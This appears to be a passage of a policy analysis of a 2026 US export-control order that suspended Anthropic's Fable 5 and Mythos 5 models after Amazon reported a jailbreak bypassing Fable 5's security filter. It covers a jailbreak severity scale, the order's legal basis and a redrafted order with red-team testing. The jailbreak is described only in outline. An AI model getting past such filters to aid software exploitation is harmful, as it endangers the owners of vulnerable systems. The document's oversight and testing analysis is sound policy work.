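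A third letter withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

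The letter does not define those circumstances. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter also provides no notice, hearing or appeal if the controls return, and nothing for customers whose businesses the shutdown disrupted.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

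1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
2. For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further at all", scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Amazon's finding would probably get that rating if Anthropic's comparison is right.

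The first question measures marginal harm, so the score changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have scored well above zero, but would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

An authority could use such a scale to announce in advance when it will act, for instance at CJS-3 or above, but it would first need to fix some weaknesses in the scale. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on the fourth question, even though a foreign intelligence service may have found it too. If each model is scored separately, each of several equally dangerous models could be excused because the others exist, as in the bank example. A developer should not have the final say on its own model's score.

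### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

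The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence. That regulation concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for this.

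It is also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. American law does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

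The Commerce Department could argue that remote access gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can query a model many times and train its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The export rules already exclude object code (the form of a program that computers run) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

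Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers two narrower theories. Under the first, the government could control the weights alone, but that would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the fault. Under the second, the government could treat dangerous answers as the controlled technology, because the law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. The second theory would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them, which was in dispute.

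Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, what would end the restriction, and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act. No reply from Lutnick is public. Kessler later testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

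Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether remote access is an export.

### Assessing the order

The order's main strength was speed. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and both models were offline within five hours. Congress had not given officials a better tool for an urgent case. Officials also eased the restriction in stages and lifted it after testers had examined the safeguards. The table compares the rest of the design with the standards from earlier sections.

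| Part of the design | What happened | Assessment | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A credible company reported a bypass, and Anthropic did not deny that it worked | Enough for a narrow order, too little for a shutdown | Whether officials repeated the test first or had other intelligence |
| Weighing | Officials published no comparison of the possible harms | Poor, because lawful users included people defending computer systems | Any internal estimate |
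| Scope | Two models and every foreigner, which in practice meant every user | Much too broad | Why the order included Mythos 5, and whether officials expected a worldwide shutdown |
| Authority | A letter from the Commerce Secretary under export law | Fast, but the law fits badly and nobody independent had to approve it | The department's full legal reasoning |
| Evidence duty | The reported letter set no test, though CAISI later examined the safeguards | Useful work, but nothing obliged anyone to do it | CAISI's methods and results |
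| Time limit | "Until further notice" | Poor, even though the order lasted only 18 days | Whether officials had an end date in mind |
| Protections | A 90-minute warning, no written account of the facts, and a licence application as the stated way back | Poor | What officials told Anthropic in private |
| Release conditions | None at the start, and three general commitments at the end | Poor, because Anthropic could not know what would be enough | The exact commitments, and what would bring the controls back |

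The order's broad scope also worked against its purpose by cutting off security teams in allied countries that were using Mythos to repair software. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union was offered access in early June and lost it days later. A month without those repairs could leave more systems open to attack than the bypass put at risk, although nobody has published the figures needed to check.

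Political motives are harder to assess. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a threat, because none was as capable as Mythos. That is a legitimate reason to treat Anthropic differently, but only if the bypass gave access to those greater capabilities. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. Publishing a comparison with other models would have helped the government answer the suspicion that the order was revenge.

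### The order redrafted

This version assumes that Congress has given the Commerce Department the power to restrict a model on specific and credible evidence. The test figures are illustrative.

*Provisional order to Anthropic, Friday 12 June 2026, 6 pm*

1. This order aims to prevent people whom Anthropic has not vetted from using Fable 5 to find or exploit software flaws that other widely available models cannot find.
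2. Amazon reported a technique that gets past Fable 5's filter. CAISI repeated it today on the version now on sale. We attach the prompts, the outputs and a record of every attempt. We do not know whether the technique works on harder tasks.
3. By 10 pm tonight, Anthropic must widen the filter so that Fable 5 sends all security requests it recognises to Opus 4.8. Other uses may continue. Current partners keep Mythos 5, but Anthropic may not add new ones.
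4. CAISI will try the technique again on Sunday. If it still works more than once in 100 attempts, Anthropic must withdraw Fable 5 from general use that day.
5. CAISI will choose 100 flaws that Mythos 5 has found. It will make three attempts at each with Fable 5, using the technique and the filter as it stood this morning, and three each with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic must provide access by Sunday noon.
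6. If Fable 5 finds no flaw that the others miss, this order ends at once. If it finds ten or more, the order ends when a new filter has withstood a week of attacks by CAISI's testers. For any other result, CAISI will test 100 more flaws.
7. This order expires on 24 June at 6 pm. A judge may renew it only for as long as an unfinished test or filter check requires.
8. A judge will hear Anthropic on Tuesday 16 June. The department must justify the order, and disclose its contacts about the case with Anthropic's competitors and with political officials.
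9. Security teams that need Fable 5 can request an exemption and will get an answer within a day.
10. The department will publish the results without dangerous details. If Fable 5 passes, the Treasury will compensate Anthropic for lost profit, up to its audited daily figure.

The 12 days come from the test plan. Testing four models three times on each of 100 flaws requires 1,200 attempts. If each attempt takes four hours and CAISI can run 50 at once, testing takes 96 hours, or four days. Access takes two days, checking takes two, and the reply and decision together take two. The last two days allow for breakdowns. If Fable 5 found none of the 100 flaws, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that the technique reaches no more than about 3 per cent of flaws of that kind.

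The redraft need not have been much slower. CAISI could have repeated Amazon's result in a few hours on Friday if Amazon had handed over its prompts on Thursday night. Otherwise the order might have slipped to Saturday. The greater risk is in clause 3, because a hastily widened filter might still miss the requests that the original filter failed to recognise. If the technique did unlock Mythos's strongest abilities, attackers would have had up to two more days to use it. An official who had good evidence of that on Friday should have withdrawn Fable 5 immediately and kept the other clauses.

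The government would also have had to share more. Anthropic's engineers and the judge would have seen Amazon's report. Companies may be less willing to report problems if their names come out, though the press named Amazon within a day. The published thresholds would have told attackers roughly what the government considers dangerous. The government could have kept intelligence about a China-linked group secret, but it could not have renewed the order on that intelligence alone.

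Officials would also have lost bargaining power under the redraft, because passing a test would have ended the restriction without any promises from Anthropic. Lutnick obtained promises about the company's future models before lifting the real order, and Kessler told Congress that other developers now know what BIS can do if they stay out of the voluntary review the president set up in June.
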